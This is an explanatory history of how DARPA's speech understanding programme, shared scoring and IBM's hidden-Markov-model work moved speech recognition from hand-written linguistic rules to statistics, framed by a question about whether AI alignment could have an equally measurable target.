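# How scored DARPA evaluations moved speech recognition from linguistic rules to statistics, and whether AI alignment has a target as measurable

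## What was speech recognition trying to do, and why did American funding for it collapse?

Automatic speech recognition systems convert spoken language into written words. Engineers have worked on them since the early 1950s, and for decades they disagreed about how to build them. In the 1970s most American researchers tried to write what linguists and AI researchers knew about language into their programs. By the mid-1990s nearly all of them trained statistical models on recorded speech, and machine translation was moving the same way. Between those periods, DARPA, the US defense research agency, began testing rival laboratories' systems on the same recordings and counting their mistakes in the same way.

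Speech researchers who agreed on little else came to accept a common score. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and its researchers disagree about methods and about what would count as progress. Some ask whether a score could do for their field what it did for speech recognition. Answering that requires knowing what the speech score measured and how much of the change in speech recognition it caused.

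### From sound to words

People hear speech as separate words, but speakers run one word into the next without a gap. The silences that do occur are often inside a word, as when the lips close for the p in "open". Bhimani (1964), in *Multidimensional Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force, used the continuous movement from one word to the next to distinguish normal speech from words pronounced one at a time.

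Individual sounds also change with their neighbours. The tongue touches the roof of the mouth further forward for the k of "key" than for the k of "cool", and the n of "ten" sounds more like an m in "ten boys". A child's voice differs from a man's, accents vary, and nobody says a word exactly the same way twice. Some phrases also sound nearly alike, such as "grey tape" and "great ape", which differ mainly in which word the t belongs to. A recognizer has to work out where the words begin and which words they are, and the sound alone is not enough to determine either.

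Early machines avoided most of this. Bell Laboratories built Audrey in 1952, and it recognized the ten digits with 90% accuracy when its inventor was speaking, according to *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021), a history for the Computer History Museum. Fifteen years later, a device by Genung Clapper at IBM recognized the words one through nine, according to Science News, and Clapper had designed it to cope with the variability of human voices.

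Two approaches competed in the 1960s and early 1970s. One was template matching, in which an engineer stores a recording of each word. The program stretches or squeezes each new utterance to allow for differences in speaking speed, compares it with every stored recording and picks the closest. This method needs no theory of language, and it suits a small vocabulary, a familiar speaker and pauses between words. But every new word needs a template, a new speaker may need a new set, and without pauses nothing marks which stretch of sound to compare with each template.

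The alternative was a rule-based system, a program that relied on hand-written rules, grammars and dictionaries. It guesses at the sounds, looks for dictionary words that could contain them, discards word strings that the grammar forbids, and keeps the highest-ranking guess. Generative linguistics, the tradition that grew from Noam Chomsky's work, offered a model for the grammars. *On the goals of linguistic theory* (2024) explains that linguists in this tradition represent a language by rewrite rules that together derive its grammatical sentences. For example, a sentence may consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase of an article and a noun, and so on down to the words. Engineers expected to need help from linguists. *Machine recognition of human language*, a mid-1960s survey for electrical engineers, referred readers to phoneticians, linguists, psycholinguists and neurophysiologists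 as a bare minimum.

A grammar of this kind classifies strings as permitted or forbidden. Suppose a naval officer asks a database to "show all ships in port" and the recognizer cannot determine whether the officer said that or "show ships in the port". Both are good English, so the grammar cannot rank them, and the programmer has to find another way to choose.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the recognizer chooses wrongly and prints "show ships in the port". The usual measure of such a failure is the word error rate, which compares the output with a correct transcript. It adds the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I), and divides by N, the number of words actually spoken:

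word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The officer spoke five words. The recognizer dropped "all" and added "the", which makes one deletion and one insertion, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40%. The scoring procedure lines up the two strings in whatever way needs the fewest corrections. Comparing them position by position would have given three wrong words ("ships" for "all", "in" for "ships", "the" for "in") and a rate of 60%. Because extra words count as errors, a recognizer that inserts enough of them can score above 100%. The measure also ignores meaning. Dropping "all" might change which ships the officer sees, while adding "the" changes almost nothing, but each error adds 20 percentage points to the rate.

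The rate depends on the recordings as much as on the program. Researchers who build a system from examples therefore divide the examples into training data, which they use to set the system's parameters, and test data, which they keep back to score it. Without this division, a system can score well by fitting accidental features of its examples. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, gives the standard illustration from curve fitting. A polynomial of high enough degree will pass exactly through any set of observed points but will usually predict the next point badly.

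Two laboratories' results aren't comparable if each chooses its own test data, even if those data are kept separate from the data used to build the system. Audrey scored 90% on ten words spoken by one man. A system that got 80% of the words right in ordinary sentences from strangers would have been much better, despite its lower score.

### Why few researchers counted words

Training data are useful only if a program can learn about language from examples, and by the 1960s many American linguists and AI researchers doubted that it could learn much. Their predecessors had been more optimistic. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) describes how language researchers took up information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of messages as random sequences of symbols, in the 1950s and had replaced it with formal grammar and logic by the 1970s.

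Chomsky gave the best-known argument against the statistical approach in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He compared two strings, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model of grammar would rule out both as equally remote from English. Yet any English speaker can tell that the first is grammatical, though nonsensical, and that the second is ungrammatical. Chomsky concluded that grammar must consist in something other than the frequency of word strings.

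Pereira found that Chomsky's argument tacitly assumes a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. That is true if the modeller uses observed frequencies as probabilities, a poor method because it fits the training data too closely. Smoothing methods reserve some probability for unseen events. I. J. Good published one, based partly on Alan Turing's ideas, in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

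Pereira then ran the test. His model estimates how likely a word y is to follow a word x by way of a hidden class c:

p(y | x) = sum over all c of p(y | c) × p(c | x)

The classes let the model generalize. "Green ideas" may never have occurred, but if words used like "green" often precede words used like "ideas", the pair gets a reasonable probability. The classes also keep the model small. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of every pair has 100 million entries, while a model with 16 classes needs about 320,000. Pereira trained a 16-class model on newspaper text, without giving it any information about grammar, and multiplied the probabilities along each string. The grammatical string came out about 200,000 times more probable than the other.

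This shows that Chomsky's example does not rule out every statistical model. It does not show that grammar is a matter of probability, which linguists still debate. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, by Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, examined a newer proposal to base a theory of grammar on the probability of word strings. Chomsky also made a stronger argument. A model that uses only the last few words cannot connect "man" with "is" in "The man who said that…is arriving today" once the clause in the middle grows long enough. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, thinks his own generation of statistical researchers forgot this point too easily, though he grants that engineers gained more from the common short-range connections than from the rare long ones. Even a rough ranking is very useful to a recognizer choosing between two likely strings.

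But Pereira's reply came 43 years after the book. In the meantime, the argument prevailed and strongly influenced students. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech group, Liberman recalls suggesting to Church in the late 1970s that he attach probabilities to the rules in his MIT dissertation on speech recognition. Church answered by quoting one of his professors in the AI laboratory: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

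### John Pierce and the end of the money

Doubts about statistics influenced the methods researchers chose, but the loss of their funding had more to do with John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor, named the device, and directed work on the first communications satellites, so funders listened when he judged a line of engineering hopeless.

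Pierce turned first to translation, as chair of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The National Academy of Sciences set up the committee in April 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had been funding work on machine translation for about a decade. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn a source text into a useful target text, with no human translator or editor. The committee found that nobody had yet done this for general scientific text, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

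After eight years of work, the Georgetown University project still needed human editors to make its output useful, and the edited translations took longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In one reading test, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also saw little reason to meet "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation", since the supply of translators already exceeded demand.

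Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translations were poor but faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian. He also objects that the committee printed recent output on unprepared text beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration and observed that the older ones read better, though the demonstration's builders had designed it for a small, restricted set of sentences. He adds that the committee's figure of $20 million in government spending over ten years included grants for other things, and puts American spending on machine translation closer to $12–13 million.

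The committee wanted the government to fund linguistics as a science, whatever its practical use, and Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics. It also complained that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, and put practical methods of evaluation first on its list of work on translation. It thought it wise to continue with machine translation "in the name of science", as long as nobody expected practical results soon. Later accounts left out most of this. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, wrote that the committee did not advocate spending on further machine translation research. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, although the Georgetown project had already lost its funding after 1963 and a group at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

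In 1969 Pierce published a shorter and ruder attack on speech recognition, a two-page letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He thought the field attracted money because it was glamorous: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He also criticized its methods. He described a typical researcher who relies on inspiration or untested rules to build an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way". Pierce wrote that such work "has been an experience, not an experiment", because nobody can tell which part failed and the next researcher has to start again.

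Pierce also argued that the general problem was out of reach. People use their sense of what a conversation is about to guess much of what is said, rather than hearing every sound and assembling the words. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, repeats his example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow talk that even a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type out anything said to it would need intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. But the example shows only that listeners rely on expectations, not that a machine needs all of a native speaker's expectations to be useful, or that it must get them by understanding what people say.

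Liberman and Church both admire the letter but differ over what would have satisfied Pierce. Liberman thinks that comparing rival methods on fixed training and test data, with an automatic measure chosen in advance, was what the "experience" needed to become an experiment. Church points out that Pierce distrusted the statistics too. Pierce acknowledged that recognizers had reached 95% correct under easy conditions, but performance fell drastically as the conditions got harder, and he could see no economically sound use for such a machine. Fixed test data address much of that objection, because a laboratory can no longer pick its own easy conditions, but they do not ensure that researchers come to understand speech better, which Pierce also demanded.

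Liberman judged that the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Bell Laboratories stopped its research on speech recognition and, according to Furui, resumed it only some years later, when Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Most other American companies and universities either left the field or kept to small problems, such as recognizing a few dozen isolated words from one known speaker. IBM was the major exception, starting a group on continuous speech two years after the letter, according to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), an abstract for a history of science conference.

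Pierce did not persuade everyone in Washington. DARPA was already sponsoring speech research at Stanford in April 1969, when Vicens completed a dissertation there, *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*. In 1971, the agency went against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee and committed $3 million a year to a five-year programme on continuous speech, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

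## Why did DARPA's first speech programme meet its numerical goal and still settle nothing?

John Pierce had chaired the committee whose advice DARPA ignored, according to the National Research Council. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, in real time and with background noise. He asked a group of specialists whether they could build it in three years. William Woods of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) recalled in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) that they said no, but thought they would have a good chance with five years and more reasonable objectives.

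The group's report, whose first author was Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), set out those objectives in 1971. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers of General American English. They would use a good microphone in a quiet room, and the system could be tuned slightly for each speaker. It would need a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, a "highly artificial syntax" and a highly constrained task. It had to keep semantic error under 10% while using about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

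### Scoring the meaning

Semantic error is the share of sentences that a system misunderstands, whatever words it prints. CMU's users searched a collection of abstracts of AI papers with spoken questions, and the program turned each sentence into a database query. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, counts a sentence as correct if its query was identical to the one a perfect transcript would have produced. A system that heard "list these articles" for "list those articles" would make a word error but probably not a semantic one. In the final test of Hearsay-II, one of CMU's two main systems, 19% of sentences had at least one wrong word, but only 9% led to a wrong query.

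This measure is closer to what a user cares about than the word error rate is, but it depends on the database. If the database can carry out only a few kinds of request, many mistakes in the words make no difference.

An experiment that Woods described at the 1975 workshop also supported the interest in meaning. People tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy in speech at each frequency over time. They got about 25% wrong, even when they could name several possibilities. When they then used a computer to look up words that fitted their partial transcriptions, and judged for themselves which words made sense together, they identified 96% of the words. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were confusions of "a" with "the". Woods took this as evidence that knowledge of the language could make up for what the sound left uncertain. DARPA's contractors therefore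 built systems that combined information about sounds, words, grammar and the subject under discussion.

### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources. One divided the sound into segments, others proposed syllables and words, and others applied the grammar. They communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard, where each posted its guesses with a credibility rating from 0 to 100. A new guess could trigger more programs. A scheduler estimated which waiting action would be most useful and ran that one first.

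Erman and colleagues describe how the system processed one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The first program cut the sound into segments and compared each with 98 stored speech sounds. The next two grouped the segments into types of syllable and looked up words containing them. This gave 90 candidate words, including four of the six the user had spoken but not "any" or "Feigenbaum".

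Another program joined neighbouring candidates into short sequences and posted four of these: "are" at the start of the sentence, "and Feldman" at the end, and two wrong ones, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin". The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", but 277 of them did not match the sound. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" scored highest at 85, while the correct word, "any", scored only 65. The system then turned to the end of the sentence, where the grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman", and "Feigenbaum" matched the sound best. Working backwards, the system added "by" and then "any", which joined "are" to complete the sentence. It also tried rivals such as "are Reddy cited by…", but none did better. Finally, it produced a query that narrowed the user's current list to papers by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

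A system that took the best-rated word at each point would have gone wrong at the second word. Hearsay-II recovered because it could start from whichever parts of the sentence it had recognized most confidently.

BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), also proposed words from the sound and used grammar to extend them, but a central control program called the other programs directly. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), working with the System Development Corporation (SDC), put much of the control into the grammar rules.

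### Harpy and the single network

CMU's other main system, Harpy, combined most of its linguistic knowledge before it processed any speech. Its designers wrote down the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and how neighbouring words alter each other's sounds. A program then compiled these into one network.

Erman and colleagues illustrate the process with a language of six sentences. A speaker can say "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". The compiler draws the sentences as paths that share their common words, replaces each word with a diagram of its pronunciations, and adjusts the sounds where words meet. Each complete path through the finished network is one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. The network for the document task's 1,011-word language had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a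 speech sound, and took 13 hours to compile.

Recognition then meant finding the path that best matched the recording. Harpy worked through the sound from left to right, one segment at a time:

1. It extended every surviving path to each node that could come next.
2. It scored how well that node matched the current segment and added the result to the path's total.
3. Where several paths met at one node, it kept only the best.
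4. It dropped every path whose total fell too far behind the leader's.

This method is called beam search. It keeps few paths when one is clearly ahead, which makes the search quick, and more when the sound is ambiguous, so that the program can use later evidence to choose between them. Harpy usually had to match only about 3% of the nodes, but it could discard the right path if the start of a sentence matched that path poorly enough.

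Harpy took the idea of a single network from Dragon, which James Baker had built at CMU and first demonstrated in April 1974. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that IBM was also using. It searched all possible paths, which guaranteed that it found the best one but made it slow. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Dragon had an average sentence error of 51% over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, the 1972 predecessor of Hearsay-II, but ran 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy's designers kept the network, left out Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and saved time by pruning the search.

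### The final scores

CMU demonstrated Harpy on 8 September 1976. On the 1,011-word task, Reddy reported a word error rate of 3% and a semantic error of 5%, half of what the 1971 report allowed. Harpy needed 28 million instructions per second of speech, about a tenth of the limit. Reddy, who led the CMU work, called the programme one of the few cases in AI research of a five-year prediction coming true on time and within budget. Lea, who had been one of the programme's smaller contractors, gave a similar assessment in 1977. In *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, a progress report on a review for DARPA and the armed services, he wrote that Harpy had "substantially met" the goals.

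Lea later compared the final systems, and Erman and colleagues reproduce the results:

| System | Task | Test sentences | Speakers | Average number of possible next words | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (CMU) | document retrieval | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II (CMU) | document retrieval | 22 | 1 man | 33 or 46, depending on the grammar | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM (BBN) | travel planning | 124 | 3 men | 196 | 56% |
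| SDC system | data retrieval | 54 | 1 man | 105 | 76% |

SRI's half of the SDC/SRI partnership is missing because SRI ran its system only with a simulated word recognizer. The National Research Council's statement that nobody ever tested the joint system is therefore true only of SRI's part.

Hearsay-II was tested on 22 sentences from one man, too few to show whether it had met the goal. Its 9% error rate amounted to two sentences, and a third mistake would have put it over the 10% limit. Reddy gives a semantic error of 16% with the same grammar on about 100 sentences of training data, which should have been easier than new ones. The 9% figure may therefore be partly due to luck or to later improvements.

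### How much the grammar helped

The 1971 report allowed an artificial grammar, and CMU's was very restrictive. Instead of general categories such as "noun", it had categories such as "author", "topic" and "year", so it accepted only sentences that made sense as requests to this database. Only 1.7% of the roughly one million possible word pairs could occur side by side, so for most of a sentence the recognizer was choosing from a short list.

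Harpy did much worse without that help. Reddy told the 1975 workshop about tests on the vocabulary of a programming language, in which Harpy got 80–100% of its training sentences right. On test sentences the figure fell to 25–48%, according to Science Applications, Inc. The task was apparently one Reddy listed elsewhere in his talk, with 37 words and no grammar, so any word could follow any other. If so, Harpy did far worse on 37 words in any order than it did ten months later on 1,011 words in a prescribed order. Further work on the program must explain some of that difference, but Hearsay-II showed the same pattern. Reddy reports that when CMU gave it a more complex grammar, the share of sentences with at least one wrong word rose from 16% to 42%.

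The narrow grammar made the goal much easier to reach, as planned in the 1971 report. Nobody had promised a machine that could take dictation. Meeting the goal showed that a computer could recognize connected speech if it knew in advance nearly everything a person might say, but not how well any of these methods would work on ordinary English.

### Why nobody could rank the laboratories

BBN and SDC missed the goal by a wide margin, but they had attempted something harder. Lea explained that both wanted to handle a sizeable part of spoken English and do longer-term research, which left them too little time to test, refine and restrict their systems. He asked how anyone could tell whether 50% correct on a difficult task was better or worse than 95% on a much easier one.

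The field had no agreed measure of difficulty with which to answer him. The table uses the branching factor, which is the average number of words that can come next. Lea put it at 33 for the grammar that Harpy and Hearsay-II shared. Erman and colleagues give 10, 17 or 40, depending on whether the average is taken over the whole grammar, individual words or the test sentences. The branching factor also didn't predict errors reliably. In one experiment, Hearsay-II had a semantic error of 11.8% on a version of the language with a branching factor of 36, but 20.6% on a version with a branching factor of 17. The measure also ignores how alike the words sound. Reddy calculated that telling the ten spoken digits apart was like choosing among 1.18 equally likely words, compared with 5.39 for the 26 letters, many of which rhyme.

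The other remedy was to give every laboratory the same task. The laboratories had chosen their own from the beginning. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) first chose a simulated robot that moved toy blocks, according to an early project report, and SRI and SDC later took up a database of 265 American, Soviet and British warships. Each group had hoped to work on two tasks. Around the spring of 1975, Major Carlstrom, who managed the programme for DARPA, tried to make the second task the same for all of them. After a budget cut, which Donald Walker of SRI put at 20%, BBN and the SDC/SRI team each dropped their second task, which ended the plan for a common one.

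Carlstrom admitted at the workshop that DARPA had also sent its contractors in too many directions, asking them for a common task while telling them to make their tasks more relevant to the military. He thought the warships helped sell the budget but probably weren't essential to good research.

Carlstrom doubted that even a common task would have been enough. He said the system with the best total score might not have the best parts, and a system that performed badly could contain an excellent program for proposing words. Morton Bernstein of SDC said, "We do not yet know how to characterize the pieces, let alone the system."

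A comparison of the two CMU systems supports Carlstrom's point. Erman and colleagues say that Harpy and Hearsay-II worked on the same tasks with the same test data, although Hearsay-II can have been tested on only some of Harpy's 184 sentences. Harpy was faster and more accurate. The researchers could not say exactly why, but suggested a combination of three reasons. Harpy was fast enough to keep considering doubtful paths for longer. It had better rules for the sounds between words, though this was a historical accident, because Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. And its designers had spent much more time debugging and tuning it. Only the first reason relates to either system's central idea. Reddy estimated that a designer's choices allowed between one million and 100 million different systems, and thought it impossible to judge any one choice outside a complete system.

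Comparisons within a single system were more informative, but their results did not always hold for other systems. CMU found that Hearsay-II had an error rate of 33% when it started from stretches it had recognised with confidence, anywhere in a sentence, and 53% when it worked from left to right. BBN and SRI found that some forms of left-to-right search were better. Erman and colleagues thought the results differed because the other two groups had started from single words, which are unreliable, while Hearsay-II started from short sequences of words. Hearsay-II also did badly when it had to start from single words. Their explanation is plausible, but they were a party to the disagreement, and no shared test existed that could have confirmed it.

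Pierce had complained that nobody could tell which part of a recognizer had failed. The programme left a similar problem, because nobody could say with confidence which part of Harpy, its best recognizer, accounted for its success. Supporters of hand-written knowledge could credit Harpy's grammar and pronunciation rules, and supporters of statistics could credit the network it had inherited from Dragon, so neither group had a result that obliged the other to change its methods.

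### The second five years

Roberts had planned to continue for another five years, and by November 1975 the contractors had written their recommendations for a follow-on programme. Carlstrom told them at the workshop that money was running short. He did not expect DARPA to fund speech research at the same level in fiscal year 1977, whose budget was already set, but he had some hope for 1978.

Other military research managers were not much help. Bruno Beek of the Rome Air Development Center said he could not find an application that would justify the work. Simpler machines, which recognized a small vocabulary spoken with pauses between the words or phrases, were already doing well. The Federal Aviation Administration was testing one on air traffic controllers' phrases, and it recognized more than 95% of them correctly. The Navy had built another into an experimental system for training radar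 controllers.

DARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not fund a second one. The National Research Council connects this with a dispute over the final tests. Nobody had settled the details of testing at the start, and some of DARPA's own managers believed the programme had failed. J. C. R. Licklider, who had served on the 1971 study group and later ran the DARPA office responsible, thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Both explanations may be right, but the dispute over the tests can't have been the only reason, because Carlstrom's warning came ten months before Harpy's demonstration.

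Later recollections differ even on the basic facts. Liberman says the funding stopped after three years, while Jelinek of IBM remembered a six-year project in which Dragon came first. Documents from the time consistently record a five-year programme in which Harpy did best. Liberman also tells of an official barking at a spoken chess game that ran on Hearsay-I. This is only an anecdote, but it fits a real weakness of these systems, which considered only permitted sentences and so were liable to find one in any noise.

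DARPA did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until 1984. IBM meanwhile continued its research with its own money and a different aim. As Erman and colleagues noted, IBM's stated goals allowed little use of the tight restrictions on grammar and subject that DARPA's contractors had exploited, and people in the field usually called IBM's work speech recognition to distinguish it from speech understanding.

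## How did IBM's statistical recognizer work?

In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, a 2009 talk, Jelinek recalls that IBM took up speech recognition because somebody suggested it would need a great deal of computing. Around 1971, people at the company worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for everything customers wanted, and that IBM's business would then dry up. A task force studied speech recognition, and early in 1972 IBM set up a research group on continuous speech at Yorktown Heights, New York.

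By Jelinek's count, only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech. Three came from a small IBM speech group in Raleigh, North Carolina, and the fourth, Raimo Bakis, volunteered from the computer science department. Senior managers thought the group would need linguists and lent it three. Jelinek taught information theory at Cornell and had asked IBM only for a summer job. IBM offered him the manager's post after the group's first manager left to run an IBM centre in Haifa and talks with a possible successor from MIT failed. Lalit Bahl had written his doctoral thesis on information theory. Robert Mercer, a new physics graduate, was free to join because IBM had hired him for another group and then abolished it before he arrived.

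According to Juang and Rabiner's (2011) memorial tribute, *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010*, Jelinek saw speech recognition as a problem in information theory, while most researchers hoped to solve it with principles from acoustics or linguistics. He knew some linguistics himself, having sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures with his wife as a student at MIT. He had thought of changing fields until his adviser told him to finish his doctorate first.

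### Speech as a message on a noisy line

Information theorists study how to recover a message sent through a channel that garbles it, such as a telephone line with static. The receiver has only the garbled version and must work out which message most probably produced it. The IBM group treated the speaker's words as the message. The channel was everything that happened to the words on their way to the recognizer, including the speaker's voice and accent, the microphone and the first stage of signal processing.

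Let W be a string of words and A the acoustic evidence, meaning the processed recording. The recognizer should choose the W with the highest value of P(W | A), the probability that the speaker said W given that the machine received A. Nobody can estimate this directly by counting, because hardly any recording is exactly like an earlier one. Bayes' theorem offers a way round the difficulty. The probability that W and A occur together is P(W | A) × P(A), and it is also P(A | W) × P(W). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives:

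P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

The recording is the same whichever words the recognizer is considering, so P(A) is the same for every candidate and cannot affect which one wins. As Rabiner and Juang (2004), in *Statistical Methods for the Recognition and Understanding of Speech*, explain, the designer can therefore ignore it. This leaves the rule at the centre of IBM's method:

chosen W = the W that maximizes P(A | W) × P(W)

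The first factor, P(A | W), comes from the acoustic model, which gives the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words. The second, P(W), comes from the language model, which gives the probability of the words before any sound is heard. Jelinek says his group invented the names of both models.

Suppose a speaker says "recognize speech", which sounds much like "wreck a nice beach". Suppose the second phrase fits the recording twice as well but is 1,000 times less probable as English, according to the language model. The recognizer multiplies the two factors, giving "recognize speech" a score of 1 × 1,000 and "wreck a nice beach" a score of 2 × 1, so the first wins by 500 to 1. If "recognize speech" had been only 1.5 times as probable as its rival, it would have lost by 1.5 to 2, and the recognizer would have printed "wreck a nice beach".

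Hearsay-II's designers had ranked rival phrases by credibility ratings, but grammatical theory didn't determine how to weigh a phrase's acoustic fit against how likely the phrase was. In IBM's rule, both kinds of evidence are probabilities, and Bayes' theorem specifies how to combine them. The rule also lets researchers estimate the language model from ordinary text, without recordings, and the acoustic model separately from a much smaller amount of recorded speech.

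### Hidden Markov models

IBM's system simplified the sound before applying either model. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) describes the later version. Every hundredth of a second, the system took 20 measurements based on a model of the human ear, compared them with 200 stored reference patterns and output the label of the closest one. A half-second word became a string of about 50 labels. Two utterances of the same word would give similar strings but almost never identical ones, so the acoustic model had to assign a probability to every string a word might produce.

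It did this with a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states follow one another at random and each emits an observable signal. A toy model of the word "no" might have one state for the n and one for the vowel, and a signal processor with only two labels, "hum" and "open":

| State | Emits "hum" | Emits "open" | Stays in the same state | Moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5, to the vowel |
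| vowel | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5, to the end of the word |

Suppose the recording consists of "hum", "open", "open". The word starts in the n and ends in the vowel, but the labels do not reveal when the change took place. There are two possibilities:

- n, n, vowel: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.014
- n, vowel, vowel: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.049

The probability of this recording given the word "no" is the sum of the two, 0.063. The recognizer would compute the same quantity for "know how", "now" and every other candidate.

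The model needs no separate mechanism for differences in speaking speed, because it can stay longer in each state when someone speaks slowly. Bakis built models of whole words in which a state could repeat, lead to the next state or skip one, so each model could match longer or shorter pronunciations of its word. According to Bahl and colleagues, these worked very well on a 250-word vocabulary. But every user had to record several examples of every word, which is impractical for a vocabulary of thousands.

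For larger vocabularies, the group built words out of phones, the individual speech sounds. A pronunciation dictionary listed the phones in each word, and the system joined the models of those phones end to end. A user then had to record several examples of each phone instead of each word, so the system could recognize words the user had never recorded.

This brought back the problem that sounds change with their neighbours. IBM addressed it with triphones, each a model of a phone together with its neighbours on both sides. With about 50 phones there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible triphones, far too many to estimate separately, so the group used decision trees to sort similar contexts into classes that could share a model.

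### Training without marked boundaries

The probabilities in the toy model are invented, but a real system has to estimate them from recordings. IBM's method needed only a recording and a script of what the speaker had read. Nobody had to mark where each sound started and stopped, which is slow work because there is often no clear boundary. The method relied on mathematics that Leonard Baum had developed a few years earlier at the Institute for Defense Analyses (Pieraccini and Lubensky, 2005, *Spoken Language Communication with Machines*).

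The procedure, known as the forward-backward algorithm, starts with rough guesses for the probabilities and uses them to estimate where the boundaries are. In the toy recording, only the second label is in doubt. The path that assigns it to the n accounts for 0.014 of the total 0.063, or 2/9, and the path that assigns it to the vowel accounts for the other 7/9. The algorithm credits 2/9 of an "open" to the n and 7/9 to the vowel, rather than choosing one path.

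It then recalculates the model from these fractional counts. The n has emitted one "hum" and 2/9 of an "open", so its new probability of emitting "hum" is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/9), or about 0.82. The same arithmetic gives the n a new probability of about 0.18 of staying put, and updates the figures for the vowel. This round raises the probability of the recording from 0.063 to about 0.18. The new model is then used to re-estimate the boundaries, and the process repeats. Baum proved that no round can make the training recordings less probable, so the designer can continue until the gains become negligible. The result may still fall short of the best possible model, because the procedure improves on its starting guesses and can settle on a good solution near them.

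The toy example also shows the problem with having too little data. The vowel never emitted a "hum" in the one recording, so its new probability of doing so is zero, and the model would assign zero probability to any future recording that required it. IBM's *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition* (Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer, 1983) gives special attention to this problem of estimating parameters from sparse data.

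### Finding the best path

With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about 10^37 possible strings of ten words, so no machine can score each one separately. IBM adapted the Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, which avoids most of the work. At each label, and for each state, it keeps only the most probable path that ends there:

best(t, j) = the largest value, over all previous states i, of best(t − 1, i) × P(moving from i to j) × P(label t in state j)

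In the toy example, the best path ending in the n after two labels has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the best path ending in the vowel has 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. The third label must come from the vowel. A path can reach it from the n, with probability 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, or from the vowel, with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14. The algorithm keeps the second path and discards the first, because nothing later in the recording could reverse their order. It also records which state each surviving path came from, so it can trace the most probable path backwards at the end: vowel, vowel, n. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the recording's length, even though the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

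Jelinek acknowledged that this search was "sub-optimal". It finds the single most probable path, but the probability of a word string is the sum over all its paths. A string with several fairly good paths could therefore be more probable than a string with one excellent path. Bahl later developed a different search to address this problem. It needed a quick, crude comparison with the sound to suggest candidate words, which the system then examined in detail.

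James Baker independently developed the same kind of model at Carnegie Mellon. In his thesis on the Dragon system, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975), he also set out to find the most probable words given the sound, using an equation equivalent to the one above. He called his model a probabilistic function of a Markov process, Baum's term, and applied it more thoroughly than IBM did at the time. IBM's system first turned the sound into a string of phonetic symbols that contained errors, then matched words against the string, extending the most promising candidates first, whereas Dragon used a single network for everything from the grammar down to the acoustic measurements.

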